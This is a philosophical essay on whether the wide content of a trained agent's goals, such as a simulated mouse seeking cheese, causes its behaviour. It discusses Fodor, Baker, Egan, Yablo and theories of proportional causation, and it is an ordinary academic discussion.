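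Crawford's account also suggests how to defend the cross-context test against some of its critics. If the test counts only powers that survive in every context, it groups even a brain in a vat with its twin in a living body. Crawford objects that a brain in a vat doesn't behave in any sense that interests psychologists. The equivalent for the mouse would be running the weights on recorded observations without a maze, so that the network listed moves but nothing moved. A more sensible test keeps the kind of surroundings that the science assumes, such as a star for planets or a maze for mice, and exchanges only the parts whose relevance is in doubt. Under this test, replacing the cheese with wax still leaves the mouse's movements unchanged, but replacing it with grey stone changes them.

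Others have continued to defend the general argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2017 paper by Gaukroger that replies to its critics. Fodor himself conceded in 1991 that some relations affect causal powers, and he added a test that excludes those whose link with their supposed effects is merely conceptual. Even with these repairs, the argument supports less than its defenders sometimes claim, because it compares only agents that are the same inside and differ in wide content. It doesn't cover what a mouse would have done with no cheese-directed state at all, which is a comparison we often have in mind when we say that the mouse turned because it was after cheese.

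One can also reject the premise that duplicates can differ in content. Gabriel Segal points out that people have reasoned and acted on ideas of witches, ghosts and phlogiston, a substance chemists once thought was released in burning. Nothing in the environment corresponded to these ideas, yet they influenced what people did, apparently in the same way as ideas of real things. Segal infers that the content of ordinary ideas is narrow too. If he is right, the argument does not rule out content as a cause of behaviour, though the goal the two mice share would still not be specifically cheese.

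### What a narrow goal would be

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the causal argument for narrow content assumes that mental states cause behaviour by virtue of their content. If causal powers depend only on what is inside the agent, and wide content depends partly on the environment, then there must be another kind of content that duplicates share. Although the assumption is hard to give up for people, it is in doubt for the mouse, so the argument cannot show that the mouse has a narrow goal. Someone who agrees that cheese makes no difference can just as well conclude, as Stich might, that no content causes the mouse's behaviour.

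Some other arguments for narrow content also depend on facts about people. One is that we seem able to tell by introspection whether two of our thoughts have the same content. If you moved to Twin Earth, your "water" thoughts might slowly come to be about the other liquid without your noticing, which suggests you were aware of something narrower all along. Burge answers that we can know what we are thinking without being able to tell whether it is the same as what we thought before. Another argument is that conscious experience depends only on what is inside us and determines a content of its own. Neither argument gives us much reason to think a simulated mouse has a narrow goal.

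An argument from Brian Loar fits the mouse better. In his example, a diary's author might be from Earth or from Twin Earth. One entry says, "No swimming today; the water is too rough." We understand why she didn't swim without knowing which liquid she meant, and finding out would not improve the explanation. So people can share a psychological explanation without sharing a wide content. Loar also describes Paul, who believes that he has arthritis in his ankles and then hears in Paris about "arthrite". He doesn't realise that this is French for the same disease, and concludes that he has two ailments. His "French" belief doesn't combine with his "English" belief that people with arthritis should take aspirin. Here two states have the same wide content but different effects.

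We can make the same point with a second mouse that trained on the same cheese but finds it by smell. Both mice are cheese-directed in the wide sense, but if we paint the cheese blue, only the second will still find it. To predict what a mouse will do, we therefore need to know how it detects cheese. But a way of detecting cheese is not itself a goal, so it can't be the mouse's narrow goal on its own. There are three main proposals for what narrow content could be beyond a way of detecting things.

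The simplest is a description that duplicates share, such as "the clear, colourless liquid that fills the lakes around here" for people or "the yellow lump nearby" for the mouse. But "colourless" and "yellow" may be wide, as we saw, and so may "liquid" and "lake". We could replace each word with a further description, but we might never reach words that are entirely narrow.

Ned Block suggested that narrow content is a state's conceptual role, the part it plays in getting from perception through reasoning to action. This works quite well for the word "and". If someone who accepts both P and Q tends to accept P\*Q, and vice versa, then "\*" plausibly means "and". The mouse's state also has a role, since certain colour values on the left cause it and it raises the score for going left. But this role doesn't specify what would count as success. Block left open whether conceptual role is a kind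 of content. His proposal may also make content change whenever almost anything else in the system changes, so every further round of training might give the mouse a new goal.

The third proposal is Fodor's function from contexts to wide contents, which at least connects the mouse's state with cheese. A context has to include the past as well as the present. If someone moved you to Twin Earth overnight, your thoughts tomorrow morning would still be about water, and you would mistake the liquid there for it. Stephen White, who had made a similar proposal in 1982, distinguished the context in which a thinker acquires a thought from the context in which the thought occurs. The last two columns below show two forms the function might take for mice with identical weights.

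| Where the mouse trained | Where it is now | Goal, if training fixes it | Goal, if the present maze fixes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among cheese | Among cheese | Cheese | Cheese |
| Among cheese | Among wax | Cheese | Wax |
| Among wax | Among cheese | Wax | Cheese |
| Among wax | Among wax | Wax | Wax |

The mouse moves the same way in every row. The two columns follow from different theories of wide content, so we cannot choose between them by looking inside the mouse. The function therefore describes what such a theory implies about the mouse, and it is hard to see how it could cause any movement that the weights do not already cause.

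### Whether anyone can say what it is

Fodor recognised that narrow content, on his proposal, seems impossible to put into words. Any words we use to say what the twins both believe have the wide contents that they acquired on Earth. "Cheese" and "wax" are each too specific for what the two mice share, and "cheese or wax" leaves out plaster, soap and everything else that the same weights could have been trained on.

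Loar thinks this matters less than it seems. In practice we often identify someone's state of mind by reporting their words together with facts that help us interpret them, as we do with Paul and the diarist. With a trained agent we can go further and specify its inner states exactly, since its weights are in a file. But such a specification leaves out what the states are about. We could also describe a state as the one that a mouse seeking cheese shares with a mouse seeking wax, though this identifies it by the wide contents it was supposed to replace. Egan (1999), in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness*, doubts that a theory that identified states this way would explain much.

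By 1995 Fodor had given up the idea that narrow content is important for psychology. Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne have since written a book attacking narrow content more broadly. Bourget and Mendelovici (2021), in *Is Narrow Content's "Narrow Content" Narrow Content?*, summarise the book as holding that every version of the view that narrow content exists is either false or uninteresting.

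### Narrow states with wide interpretations

Egan proposes to keep narrow states and do without narrow content. On her account, a computational theory of the mind identifies a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes and the procedure it uses to do so. The mechanism's states also have contents, usually wide ones, but these belong to an interpretation that we add for a particular environment. In another environment, the same mechanism could have a different interpretation, or none.

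Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies. The "visex" is a component of a visual system that works out depth from small differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component, the "audex", sits in another creature's auditory system and works out a property of sounds. If we exchanged them, neither creature would behave differently, so Egan counts them as the same computational mechanism. She thinks there may be real cases. In the neuroscientist David Marr's theory of vision, an early stage filters the image by computing a function that smooths curves, and Egan thinks the other senses probably have a device that computes the same function.

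Burge had used Marr's theory to argue the opposite, holding that it identifies visual states by what normally causes them in the world, so different causes would mean different states. Egan answers that the theory would still describe a person's visual system correctly if we moved her to a world with different causes, although her vision might no longer work there. For example, the theory assumes that objects are rigid. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid body are enough to determine the body's three-dimensional structure, so a visual system can recover shapes from moving images by treating whatever it sees as rigid. This usually works because most things around us are rigid. In a world where things were made of jelly, the system would perform the same calculations but get the shapes wrong.

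Our mouse relies on its maze in much the same way. Its policy computes a function from seventy-five numbers to a move, and this function leads to cheese only where yellow things are cheese. The mouse need not represent that fact. If we describe the policy without mentioning cheese, we can predict the mouse's moves in any maze, including those where the yellow things are wax or sponge. Egan regards this generality as the main advantage of identifying states narrowly. To explain why such moves amount to finding cheese in this maze, we add that its yellow things are cheese.

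Christopher Peacocke objects that psychology has to explain how people come to be in states with content, and that calculations which ignore content cannot do this. Egan replies that the calculations and the interpretation explain it together. Other critics complain that on her view the states in a theory of vision are not essentially visual. She accepts this and sees nothing wrong with it. Likewise, on her view the state that turns the mouse left is not essentially a goal of any kind, which will disappoint anyone who wants the goal itself to move the mouse. Egan's account seems to me the best alternative to wide causes, because it does not need a content that nobody can state, and it still allows "cheese" to explain how the mouse finds cheese, though not why its legs move as they do.

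## Whether actions, unlike movements, depend on the environment

The argument from duplicates compares how agents move. The two mice with the same weights both turn left at the fork, so the difference between their goals seems to explain nothing about the turn. But we could also say that one mouse went to fetch cheese and the other wax. Described this way, they did different things, and the difference between their goals may help to explain why.

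We usually describe what people do by referring to things in their environment. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lilian believes that the glass in front of her contains water, and she reaches for it. A physiological answer could be enough to explain why her arm moved forward, but to explain why she was trying to get water, we would naturally mention a belief about water. Her twin on Twin Earth makes the same arm movement but is trying to get twater. If psychology explains actions rather than movements, such duplicates behave differently, and their identical movements don't show that content is irrelevant.

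### Reaching the cheese and going for it

A description of an action can involve the environment in two ways. "The mouse reached the cheese" describes a result, and it is true only if there was cheese where the mouse arrived. "The mouse was going for the cheese" describes an attempt, which may fail because the mouse arrives at a sponge instead or is stopped by a pane of glass.

Suppose we swap the two mice between their mazes. If training determines their goals, each mouse keeps its goal but gets the result the other got before. Which result a mouse gets therefore depends on what is in the maze, not on the difference between their goals. If the present maze determines their goals instead, goal and result change together, but only because the lump in the maze determines both.

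Attempts depend more closely on the goal. If training fixes its goal, a mouse trained on cheese is still going for cheese as it walks towards the wax. On the view that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Lilian's reaching is an attempt to get water because a belief about water caused it. Similarly, a left turn counts as going for cheese because a cheese-directed state caused it. So once we know that the mouse was in that state and that the state caused the turn, describing the turn as "going for cheese" adds nothing.

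The same distinctions apply to agents without bodies. A language model's network outputs a score for each token, which is a word or piece of a word, and a separate program picks one and looks up its text in a table. Picking token number 4,071 is the closest the model comes to a movement. Whether this counts as writing "jade" depends on the table, and whether writing "jade" answers a question correctly depends on the question and on what the word means. In chess, two copies of a program might choose identical moves against identical opponents, and one might still lose because a slow connection ran down its clock. So "won the game", like "reached the cheese", describes a result, and duplicates can get different results even if their goals are the same in every respect.

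### Giving content its own effect to explain

Some philosophers accept that inner properties explain the movement but hold that content explains the action. This is a version of the dual explanandum strategy (an explanandum is a thing to be explained), which starts from the observation that different properties of a cause can be relevant to different properties of its effect. For example, if a paperweight leaves a mark in something soft, the paperweight's shape explains the mark's shape, and its weight helps explain the mark's depth.

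The Stanford Encyclopedia applies this to hailing a cab, which you can do by raising an arm, whistling or stepping into the road. The physical properties of your belief explain the particular way you did it, while the content of the belief explains why what you did was hailing a cab at all. For the mouse, the weights and the colour values would explain why it turned left, and its goal would explain why it went for the cheese. At a different fork, going for the cheese would have meant turning right.

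The difficulty is that the action now seems to be brought about in two ways. Your belief's content makes what you do an act of hailing a cab. But the belief's physical properties also make your arm rise, and in the circumstances raising your arm is enough to hail a cab, so it is unclear what the content adds. Defenders of the strategy can reply that this duplication is harmless because a belief's content and its physical properties are connected, unlike an immaterial soul and a brain, which could separately cause the same arm to rise every time only by a strange coincidence.

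This objection takes a different form if the goal is wide. The left turn alone doesn't amount to going for cheese, since the mouse from the wax maze makes the same turn. We have to add whatever makes the first mouse's state directed at cheese, such as its training among cheese. That removes the duplication, but the added fact may not produce anything.

Fred Dretske's example of a vending machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, illustrates the doubt. The machine responds to a coin's intrinsic features, so a good counterfeit works as well as a real quarter, although only the real one came from a United States mint. We can add that the coin's origin determines whether the customer has bought the drink or stolen it. But the origin doesn't help make the can drop. A history of training on cheese might likewise make a left turn count as going for cheese without helping to cause the turn.

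This doubt applies less to Dretske's own version of the strategy. He identifies behaviour with the whole process in which an inner state causes a movement, and asks how the agent came to be set up so that this process occurs. For a trained agent, that is a question about how training built it. Anyone who relies on the names of actions instead still has to show that wide content causes something, and does not merely determine what we call the movement.

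### Fodor's test

Jerry Fodor tried to make this doubt precise in a 1991 paper, "A Modal Argument for Narrow Content". According to Baker (1994) in *Content and Context*, Fodor now conceded that wide content passes his earlier cross-context test if we describe the effects as actions. A request for water is still a request for water when the speaker makes it on Twin Earth, and the twin's request is still one for twater. Fodor therefore needed another reason to deny that the twins' thoughts differ in causal power.

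His new condition concerns pairs of causes and effects. Suppose that one cause has a property where the other has a different one, and that their effects also differ in some property. The first difference is responsible for the second if exchanging the properties of the causes would have exchanged the properties of the effects. Fodor's question is when such a difference between causes is also a difference in causal power. His argument about water goes roughly as follows:

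1. You think about water and drill for water. Your twin thinks about twater and drills for twater.
2. If your thoughts had been about twater, your drilling would have been drilling for twater. So the difference between the thoughts is responsible for the difference between the drillings.
3. It is a conceptual truth that thoughts which differ only in this way lead to drillings which differ only in this way. We can know it without studying anyone who drills.
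4. A difference between causes is a difference in causal power, with respect to a given difference between effects, only if the link between the two is not a conceptual truth.
5. So the difference between thinking about water and thinking about twater is not a difference in causal power with respect to drilling.

The qualification "with respect to" matters because Fodor allowed that a property might fail to be a causal power in virtue of one effect and still be one in virtue of another. He wanted being a planet to count as a causal power, and it might, because not all of its effects are trivial. It is trivial that planets have planetary orbits, but astronomers had to discover that the orbits are ellipses. To rule out wide content completely, Fodor would have to show that it has no similarly non-trivial effect.

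Stephen Stich found a counterexample to the first version of the test. Suppose water is President Bush's favourite drink. Bush might have preferred something else, so it is not a conceptual truth that thoughts about his favourite drink lead to drilling for water. That version of the test would therefore count the difference between the twins' thoughts as a difference in causal power just because we described water as Bush's favourite drink.

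Fodor responded with a second requirement, that the following must not be conceptually necessary either: if behaviour directed at water has some property, then if my thoughts are about water, my behaviour has that property. Suppose the property is "being concerned with Bush's favourite drink". On Fodor's view, the conditional is still necessary, because thoughts about water lead by definition to behaviour directed at water, and the conditional already assumes that such behaviour has the property. So mentioning Bush is no longer enough to meet Fodor's requirements.

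He contrasted this with an imagined case in which thinking about topology gives people headaches. In that case, if headaches are painful, then someone who thinks about topology is in a painful state. But this isn't conceptually necessary, because thinking about topology might not have given anyone a headache. Thoughts about topology can therefore have the power to cause pain.

The test rules out the easy answer that being after cheese causes the mouse to go for cheese. It still allows the cause to be an inner state that raises the score for going left when there is yellow on the left, because an engineer would have to examine or run the network to learn that the state has this effect.

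Fodor's argument resembles one from the 1950s and 1960s, when some philosophers held that reasons cannot cause actions because the two are logically connected. Donald Davidson replied that logical connections hold between descriptions of events, and that the events themselves can still be cause and effect. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is uninformative but true, and we can describe the same cause independently as the lighting of a match. Davidson's reply lets the mouse's inner state cause its turn, since we can describe that state by its numbers without mentioning cheese. But Fodor's question was about properties. If we replace "the cheese-directed state" with a list of numbers, we still refer to the cause of the turn, but we no longer mention the property whose relevance was in doubt.

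The test is also a problem for Fodor's own conclusion that psychology should classify thoughts by their narrow content. Suppose that you and your twin share a narrow desire for a watery liquid. It seems just as much a conceptual truth that such a desire leads to attempts to get a watery liquid. If the conceptual link disqualifies wide content, it should disqualify narrow content too, at least with respect to actions described in matching terms. Someone who accepts the test might then conclude that no content is a causal power with respect to such actions.

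### The same answer on two quiz shows

Fodor thought that any difference wide content makes to effects follows from the meanings of the words, and Baker offers a case meant to be a counterexample. In English, "jade" refers to two minerals that look similar, nephrite and the much more valuable jadeite. Baker imagines a second community where the word that sounds like "jade" refers only to jadeite. A lives among English speakers, and B, an exact duplicate of A, lives in the second community. Neither knows that there are two minerals. When A thinks about jadeite or nephrite, B thinks about jadeite.

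Each woman appears on a quiz show in her own community, where the host shows her a green stone and asks her to identify it for the grand prize. Both stones are nephrite, and both women reply, "The stone is jade." A wins because her answer is right, and B loses because hers is wrong. They remain duplicates until A hears applause and B hears groans.

Under Fodor's condition, the causes are brain states of the same type that differ in what would make the beliefs true. The effects are identical sounds, but one is a winning answer and the other a losing one. Baker argues that if A's belief had shared the truth conditions of B's, A would have lost. She argues that this is not a conceptual truth, because if someone had asked the same question outside a quiz show, neither answer would have won or lost anything. Winning also has further effects, since A can retire on the money while B returns to a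 dreary job. Baker concludes that wide content meets Fodor's condition.

One might object that psychologists are not interested in winning answers. Baker replies that some might be, for example when they treat a child who gives wrong answers although he seems to know the right ones. She adds that Fodor's condition applies to causes in general, not only to those in psychology.

Fodor could perhaps treat the case as he treated Bush's favourite drink. On A's show, saying that the stone is jadeite or nephrite wins the prize. If statements with that content win and A's belief leads her to make one, then her statement wins, and this conditional seems as necessary as the one about Bush. Baker gets a different result because she counts winning itself as the property of the effect, where Fodor could insist on "saying that the stone is jadeite or nephrite". It is hard to say which of them applies the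 condition correctly, because Fodor never wrote out the amended version and Baker calls her own wording a guess that needs more work. Christensen (1992) goes further in *Causal powers and conceptual connections*, arguing that Fodor relies on inconsistent interpretations of the condition and that no consistent one gives the results he claimed.

### Where the winning happens

Baker counts winning as a property of the sound that A makes, which would make it a property of her behaviour. But the sound wins because of the rules of the show and the meaning of "jade" where she says it. A contestant who had never heard of jade and guessed the word would have won the same prize. In the story, the community's use of the word determines both what A believes and which answers the host accepts. The belief and the prize could therefore be correlated even if the belief's content did not help her win.

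We can separate them by swapping the two women just before the question. Baker considers this swap and distinguishes two senses of "winning answer". In the first sense, it is the correct answer, whether or not anyone recognises it. A still gives the winning answer in B's studio, because her belief keeps its truth conditions, but nobody there realises this and she gets no money. Baker accepts that B's incorrect answer would meanwhile make B rich. In the second sense, the winning answer is the one the judges accept. Here Baker imagines an international Quiz Show Olympics, where translators work out what each contestant means. A wins there and B loses, although both face the same judges.

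If winning means being correct, the difference in content does make a difference to the answer. But the answer is correct just because it has this content and the stone is nephrite, so the connection is almost as close as the one between wanting cheese and going for cheese. A correct answer also earns nothing until somebody notices that it is correct. At the Olympics, by contrast, wide content has an effect that we could hardly dismiss as a matter of description. The translators find out which language each contestant speaks, and the judges give the money to A as a result.

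An engineer could arrange something similar for the mice. Suppose she reads each mouse's training log when the mouse reaches its lump, then keeps the file of the mouse that trained on cheese and deletes the other. The history that arguably makes one mouse cheese-directed would then determine which mouse still exists the next day. Similarly, if a grading program marks "jade" right in one training run of a language model and wrong in another, the two copies may soon write different things.

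In all these cases, the difference has its effect after the agent has acted. The translators can't begin until A has spoken, and the engineer reads the log after the mouse has turned. Baker's example is therefore a good objection to the claim that wide content never affects anything beyond our descriptions, but it gives no reason to think that A said "jade" because her belief was about jadeite or nephrite rather than jadeite alone. Even if we count the prize as a consequence of A's behaviour, she and B behaved the same way up to that point.

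### Planets and cash machines

Baker's second objection does not depend on the quiz shows. In 1991 Fodor held that being a planet is a causal power, and that it could distinguish two molecularly identical chunks of rock. Baker points out that this contradicts Fodor's earlier claim that microstructure determines causal powers. If only one of the rocks is a planet, they differ in causal powers, so by the earlier claim they must differ in microstructure, which they do not.

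Baker would give up the claim about microstructure. Fodor could try to keep it for minds alone, but he would then need a reason to treat minds differently from planets. Baker thinks his reason is that psychological laws operate through mechanisms in the brain, and that what happens in those mechanisms depends only on local structure. She answers that the same mechanism can carry out different processes. The mechanism that a cash machine uses to pay out money from an account could instead issue green slips of paper whose numbers tell a manager which employees to lay off.

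This is a fair answer to anyone who infers that, because two mechanisms are the same, everything they do must be of the same kind. Likewise, a network that outputs the number 3 might be steering a mouse in one program and selecting a chess move in another. But the mechanism still explains the movement, as it does with Burge's heart and the organ that pumps waste. The motor and rollers explain why a sheet comes out of the slot, whatever the paper is for.

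### The movement that both agents make

Stephen Yablo defends wide content as a cause but prefers not to rely on the difference between actions. In *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers*, he says that he and his twin do different things, because he reaches for water and his twin reaches for twater. But they also both reach out, so he takes on the harder task of showing that a desire for water can be a cause even of this shared behaviour.

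He seems right to want more than this reply offers. When we say that the mouse turned left because it was after cheese, we are usually explaining why it turned left. The reply instead explains why its turn was a case of going for cheese. That is little help in predicting whether the mouse will turn left at the next fork, because the mouse from the wax maze would turn left there too.

The duplicates also share some actions that involve the environment. Both mice go to the yellow lump. This is an action in the ordinary sense, since it relates the mouse to something outside it and can be done by turning left, turning right or going straight ahead. Crawford, who argues that twins belong to the same psychological kind, could accept this as the behaviour that a science of such mice should explain. The goal of getting cheese can help cause this behaviour only if it is relevant to something that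 the mouse from the wax maze also does.

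## Whether a goal makes a difference: counterfactuals and interventions

Yablo wants to hold that a desire for water helps cause the reaching movement he shares with his twin, and he distinguishes two reasons for doubting this. One, the threat from below, comes from the exclusion principle, which says that if factors distinct from X already guarantee an outcome, then X is causally irrelevant to it. For example, a boy in a Ray Bradbury novel points at the eastern sky at dawn and imagines that he makes the sun rise, but the sun would have risen without him. However, the physical state of the boy's brain also seems to guarantee that his finger moves, and by the same principle his decision would then be causally irrelevant to that movement.

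This is Kim's wider worry about mental properties, so it applies even to a goal wholly inside the mouse. The threat from within, the argument from duplicates, applies only to goals that depend on the environment. In this argument, the rival cause is an inner surrogate, a state that the mouse shares with its duplicate in the wax maze.

### Causes with the right amount of detail

Yablo answers the worry that physical states exclude mental states as causes by treating mental states as parts of physical states. He uses "part" in an unusual sense, in which drinking the hemlock is part of guzzling it because to guzzle is to drink in a particular way. A whole of this kind does not make its parts irrelevant. In his best-known example, Sophie the pigeon pecks at every red thing and nothing else, and someone shows her a crimson patch. The patch's being crimson is enough to make her peck, but that doesn't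 make its being red irrelevant. If the mouse's goal is part of the state of its network as red is part of crimson, the state of the network doesn't exclude the goal as a cause either.

That still leaves two candidate causes, and Yablo prefers the one with the right amount of detail for the effect. He says that one possible cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first been present without the second. His proportionality condition is that c causes e only if

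(i) no part of c screens off c from e, and

(ii) c screens off from e anything that has c as a part.

Being crimson fails (i), because Sophie would also have pecked at a scarlet patch, so being red was enough. Being coloured fails (ii), because she would not have pecked at a patch that was coloured but not red. Being red meets both requirements. Likewise, if the mouse would still have turned left with the same goal but slightly different activations (the numbers its network computes from an observation), the goal is a better candidate for the cause of the turn than its exact activations.

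Screening off then seems to count against wide goals. If the mouse had been in the same inner state without being after cheese, it would still have turned left, so the surrogate screens off the goal. Yablo replies that his condition only forbids a cause's own parts from screening it off. He calls a state with content "thick" if it includes enough inner detail to leave a surrogate when we remove everything outside the agent, and "thin" if it doesn't. Being after cheese by looking for yellow is thick, since it includes looking for yellow. Being after cheese in some way or other is thin, because the mouse that finds cheese by smell is also after cheese. So looking for yellow can screen off the thin goal without violating proportionality.

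To rule out thin states, an opponent would need what Yablo calls superproportionality, which requires that no other candidate screens off the cause and that the cause screens off every other candidate. He thinks this demand is absurd, and adapts an argument from Bertrand Russell against it. Suppose c causes a later event e by way of an intermediate event d. Without d, c would not have led to e, and given d, it makes no difference to e whether c occurred. Superproportionality would therefore disqualify every cause that works through an intermediate step. In the mouse, the inner state that produced the high score for going left would not count as a cause, because the score is an intermediate step.

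This is a good argument against superproportionality, but a weaker principle could make an exception for intermediate steps and still exclude wide goals. The score screens off the inner state because the state works through the score. But being after cheese does not work through looking for yellow, since the goal did not produce the looking. Yablo regards the two kinds of screening off as alike and leaves the details to other papers, so someone who already doubts that wide goals are causes can reasonably treat the two kinds differently.

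### What a wide cause could add

Even if nothing rules out a wide goal as a cause of behaviour, we need a reason to mention it. Yablo offers three models of how a cause that extends beyond the agent could suit an effect better than a cause inside the agent.

In the unity model, something outside the agent unites a varied collection of inner states. Yablo borrows W. V. Quine's example of a cat that jumps onto a roof because it wants to get onto it. Many different brain states could have amounted to this desire, and Quine thought no manageable anatomical description would cover just those. Yablo adds that he gets anxious whenever he believes he is in Paris. He could think of himself as being there in endlessly many ways, and listing them without mentioning Paris would be hopeless.

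In the matching model, the effect depends on whether an inner state fits the environment, and hardly at all on what either is like. For example, someone wins a game show because most of her beliefs about snack food are true. Listing those beliefs (salty snacks make you thirsty, most people prefer regular pop to diet) and the facts that make them true would be too specific, because she would also have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts and her beliefs had both been different. For a trained mouse, the parallel effect would be getting the reward. Suppose each mouse learns to seek whichever colour the cheese has in its own maze. Each then gets the reward because the colour it seeks matches the colour of the cheese. But getting the reward, like winning the prize on Baker's quiz shows, is a result rather than a movement.

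The tracking model comes closer to explaining what the agent does. Yablo takes an example from Timothy Williamson, who holds that knowledge can be a better explanation than belief. A man keeps digging in a mine because he knows that it contains gold. A true belief might not have kept him there, because he might have inferred it from the false information that there is gold in exactly this spot, when it is somewhere else in the mine. He would then be likely to find no gold, drop the belief and stop digging. Similarly, seeing a ball is a better explanation of why you catch it than having an accurate impression of where it is at one moment, because someone who sees the ball is well placed to keep following it.

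The digger's knowledge that there is gold in the mine is wide, since he can know this only if the gold is there. It helps explain why he keeps digging, because the mine will keep affecting him. Two men who are exactly alike inside will dig in the same way until one of them comes across evidence that the other doesn't. Similarly, a mouse that is still learning will keep approaching yellow lumps only if they keep bringing reward. Williamson's example therefore gives wide states a role in explaining behaviour over time. But at a single fork, with fixed weights and the same observations, there is no later evidence through which the difference between cheese and wax could affect what the mouse does.

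### Twenty trained policies

An invented example shows where the unity model helps. Suppose we train twenty policies from different random starting weights, each with a colour camera and a smell sensor. We give ten of them, chosen at random, a reward of 1 for reaching cheese, which is yellow and has a distinctive smell. The other ten get a reward of 1 for reaching water, which looks blue. We then fix the weights and put every policy at a fork with cheese on the left and water on the right. The cheese-trained policies all go left, and the water-trained policies all go right.

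Six of the cheese-trained policies respond to yellow and four to the smell, and no two of the twenty policies have the same activations at the fork, because of their random starts. We can now try several rules of the form "a policy goes left if and only if …". We say that a policy is after cheese if it trained on cheese, so that we don't infer its goal from the turn we want to predict.

| The policy goes left if and only if … | Correct predictions out of 20 |
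|---|---|
| it has the activations of the first cheese-trained policy | 11 |
| it seeks yellow | 16 |
| it seeks yellow or the smell of cheese | 20 |
| it is after cheese | 20 |

The first rule is right about one cheese-trained policy and all ten water-trained ones. The second fails for the four policies that use smell. The goal predicts behaviour better than any single internal code, and it covers both the policies that use colour and those that use smell without listing them separately. It also screens off the first policy's exact activations, since the other nine policies sought cheese and went left without those activations.

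Because we assigned the reward functions at random, this comparison supports the claim that training on cheese instead of water caused the policies to go left. It also shows that the cheese-trained policies share a feature that is relevant to the turn and that no single pattern of activations captures. It doesn't show that this feature is a goal directed at cheese in particular, because cheese and water also differ in colour and smell. If we trained ten more policies on wax that looks and smells like cheese, they would go left too. The rule "it is after cheese" would then be right about only 20 of the 30 policies, while "it seeks yellow or the smell of cheese" would be right about all 30.

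The other comparison uses a single policy. We return a cheese-trained policy to the fork and replace the cheese with the same wax, and it still goes left. So whether the lump is really cheese makes no difference to this turn. If the present maze determines the goal, the swap changed the goal without changing the movement. If training determines the goal, the swap left it unchanged, and we need the earlier comparison between duplicates trained separately on cheese and wax, which also turn the same way.

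Both comparisons can be right, because the mouse's turn depends on whether it is after cheese or water, but not on whether it is after cheese or lookalike wax. When someone asks whether the mouse turned left because it was after cheese, they usually have the contrast with water in mind, whereas the argument from duplicates uses the contrast with wax.

### Objections to proportionality

The goal's advantage over the exact activations makes it a better cause only if causes have to be proportional to their effects. Christian List and Peter Menzies build this requirement into their definition, on which F makes a difference to G if G would be present with F and absent without it. In one of their examples, from experiments on macaques, the aggregate firing of neurons in one brain region predicts which goal a monkey intends to reach for, and the firing of particular neurons adds nothing to the prediction.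 They conclude that the aggregate pattern causes the reach and the particular pattern does not. They would presumably also conclude that a policy's goal causes its behaviour and its exact activations do not.

McDonnell, in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, objects that if causes must be proportional to their effects, hardly any of our ordinary causal claims are true. We say that drinking hemlock killed Socrates and that the dog's bark woke the baby, but another poison would also have killed him, and a slammed door would also have woken the baby. Under proportionality, only the poison and the loud noise were causes. A defender could answer that such claims are false but acceptable in conversation. McDonnell thinks this answer is harder to give for a case on which philosophers of causation agree. Suzy throws a rock that breaks a window, and if she had not thrown it, Billy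 would have, just as accurately. Proportionality suggests that "a child's throw" broke the window and that Suzy's throw did not.

In *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, Weslake argues that the mistake is to require that every alternative to the cause would have changed the effect. He thinks it is enough that some alternative would have changed it. If nobody waters a plant, it dies, and it would also have died if someone had flooded it. Not watering it still killed it, because a moderate amount of water would have saved it. Under the strict requirement, the cause would be "receiving either no water or too much", which is much less plausible. Weslake adds that his view lets us say that the plant died because it got no water instead of a moderate amount, but deny that it died because it got no water instead of a flood. This is how the two comparisons between policies can both be right.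 His view also implies that a policy's exact activations count as a cause of its turn, because some other activations would have made it turn the other way.

Weslake explains our preference for proportional causes by what we expect from explanations. "Sophie pecked because the patch was red" gives more information about which patches would have made her peck, covers more situations, and would still have been true if the patch had been scarlet. "Sophie pecked because the patch was crimson" is true but misleading, because it suggests that another shade of red would not have worked. McDonnell likewise treats proportionality as a virtue of explanations, and notes that it therefore can't answer the exclusion argument, which is about causes.

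Jäger (2021), in *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, defends Yablo's approach. He imagines that scientists have one crimson disk and one blue disk. They pick one at random and show it to Sophie, and it happens to be crimson. If it had not been crimson, it would have been blue, and she would not have pecked. List and Menzies must therefore count its being crimson as a difference-maker, although the exact shade still seems superfluous. Jäger concludes that their test for superfluous detail is wrong. Following Yablo, he asks whether Sophie would have pecked if the disk had been red but not crimson, however unlikely that was. She would have, so the disk did not have to be crimson.

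This test has a problem with disjunctions. Suppose Sophie always pecks at worms. A red disk is also "red or attached to a worm". If the disk had met that description without being red, it would have been attached to a worm, and she would still have pecked. The test therefore implies that even redness was not required for her to peck. To solve this, Jäger excludes badly disjunctive events, roughly those whose alternatives are each much more natural than the whole. He thinks this does not exclude mental states, because being in pain, for example, may be a disjunction of a vast number of brain states but seems no less natural than any of them.

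His restriction could help the wide goal in the original group of twenty. "It seeks yellow or the smell of cheese" looks like a list of unrelated habits, united by the fact that cheese is yellow and smells that way. But this advantage disappears when the wax-trained policies are added to the group, because then the list fits all the cases and "after cheese" doesn't. Jäger's repair also doesn't affect McDonnell's everyday examples, since Socrates's death no more required drinking hemlock than the peck required crimson. On this point Weslake's account seems better, because it lets us say that the activations caused the turn and that the goal, in many contexts, gives the more useful explanation.

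### Relevance without efficacy

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit argue that a property can belong in a causal explanation of an effect without producing that effect. In *Functionalism and Broad Content* they accept that some beliefs and desires have wide content and defend a functionalist account of such states, which identifies them by their causes and effects. They use the notion of program explanation to explain how such a state can be relevant to behaviour.

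Jackson and Pettit's standard illustration is a sealed glass flask of water that cracks when the water boils. Some particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to crack it, and their momentum is efficacious. The temperature did not add a further push, but at that temperature some molecules or other were almost certain to hit the glass hard enough. Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking, as a computer program ensures that certain things will happen while the circuits make them happen. The temperature is therefore causally relevant without being efficacious. We can also infer from the temperature, but not from a list of the molecules, that the flask would still have cracked if those particular molecules had been elsewhere.

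On this account, the activations in the cheese-trained policies produce the behaviour, and the goal of reaching cheese ensures that activations of a suitable kind are present. The goal explains the turn at the fork in the way that temperature explains the crack. This is a respectable kind of explanation, because most properties in biology and economics explain things in no stronger sense.

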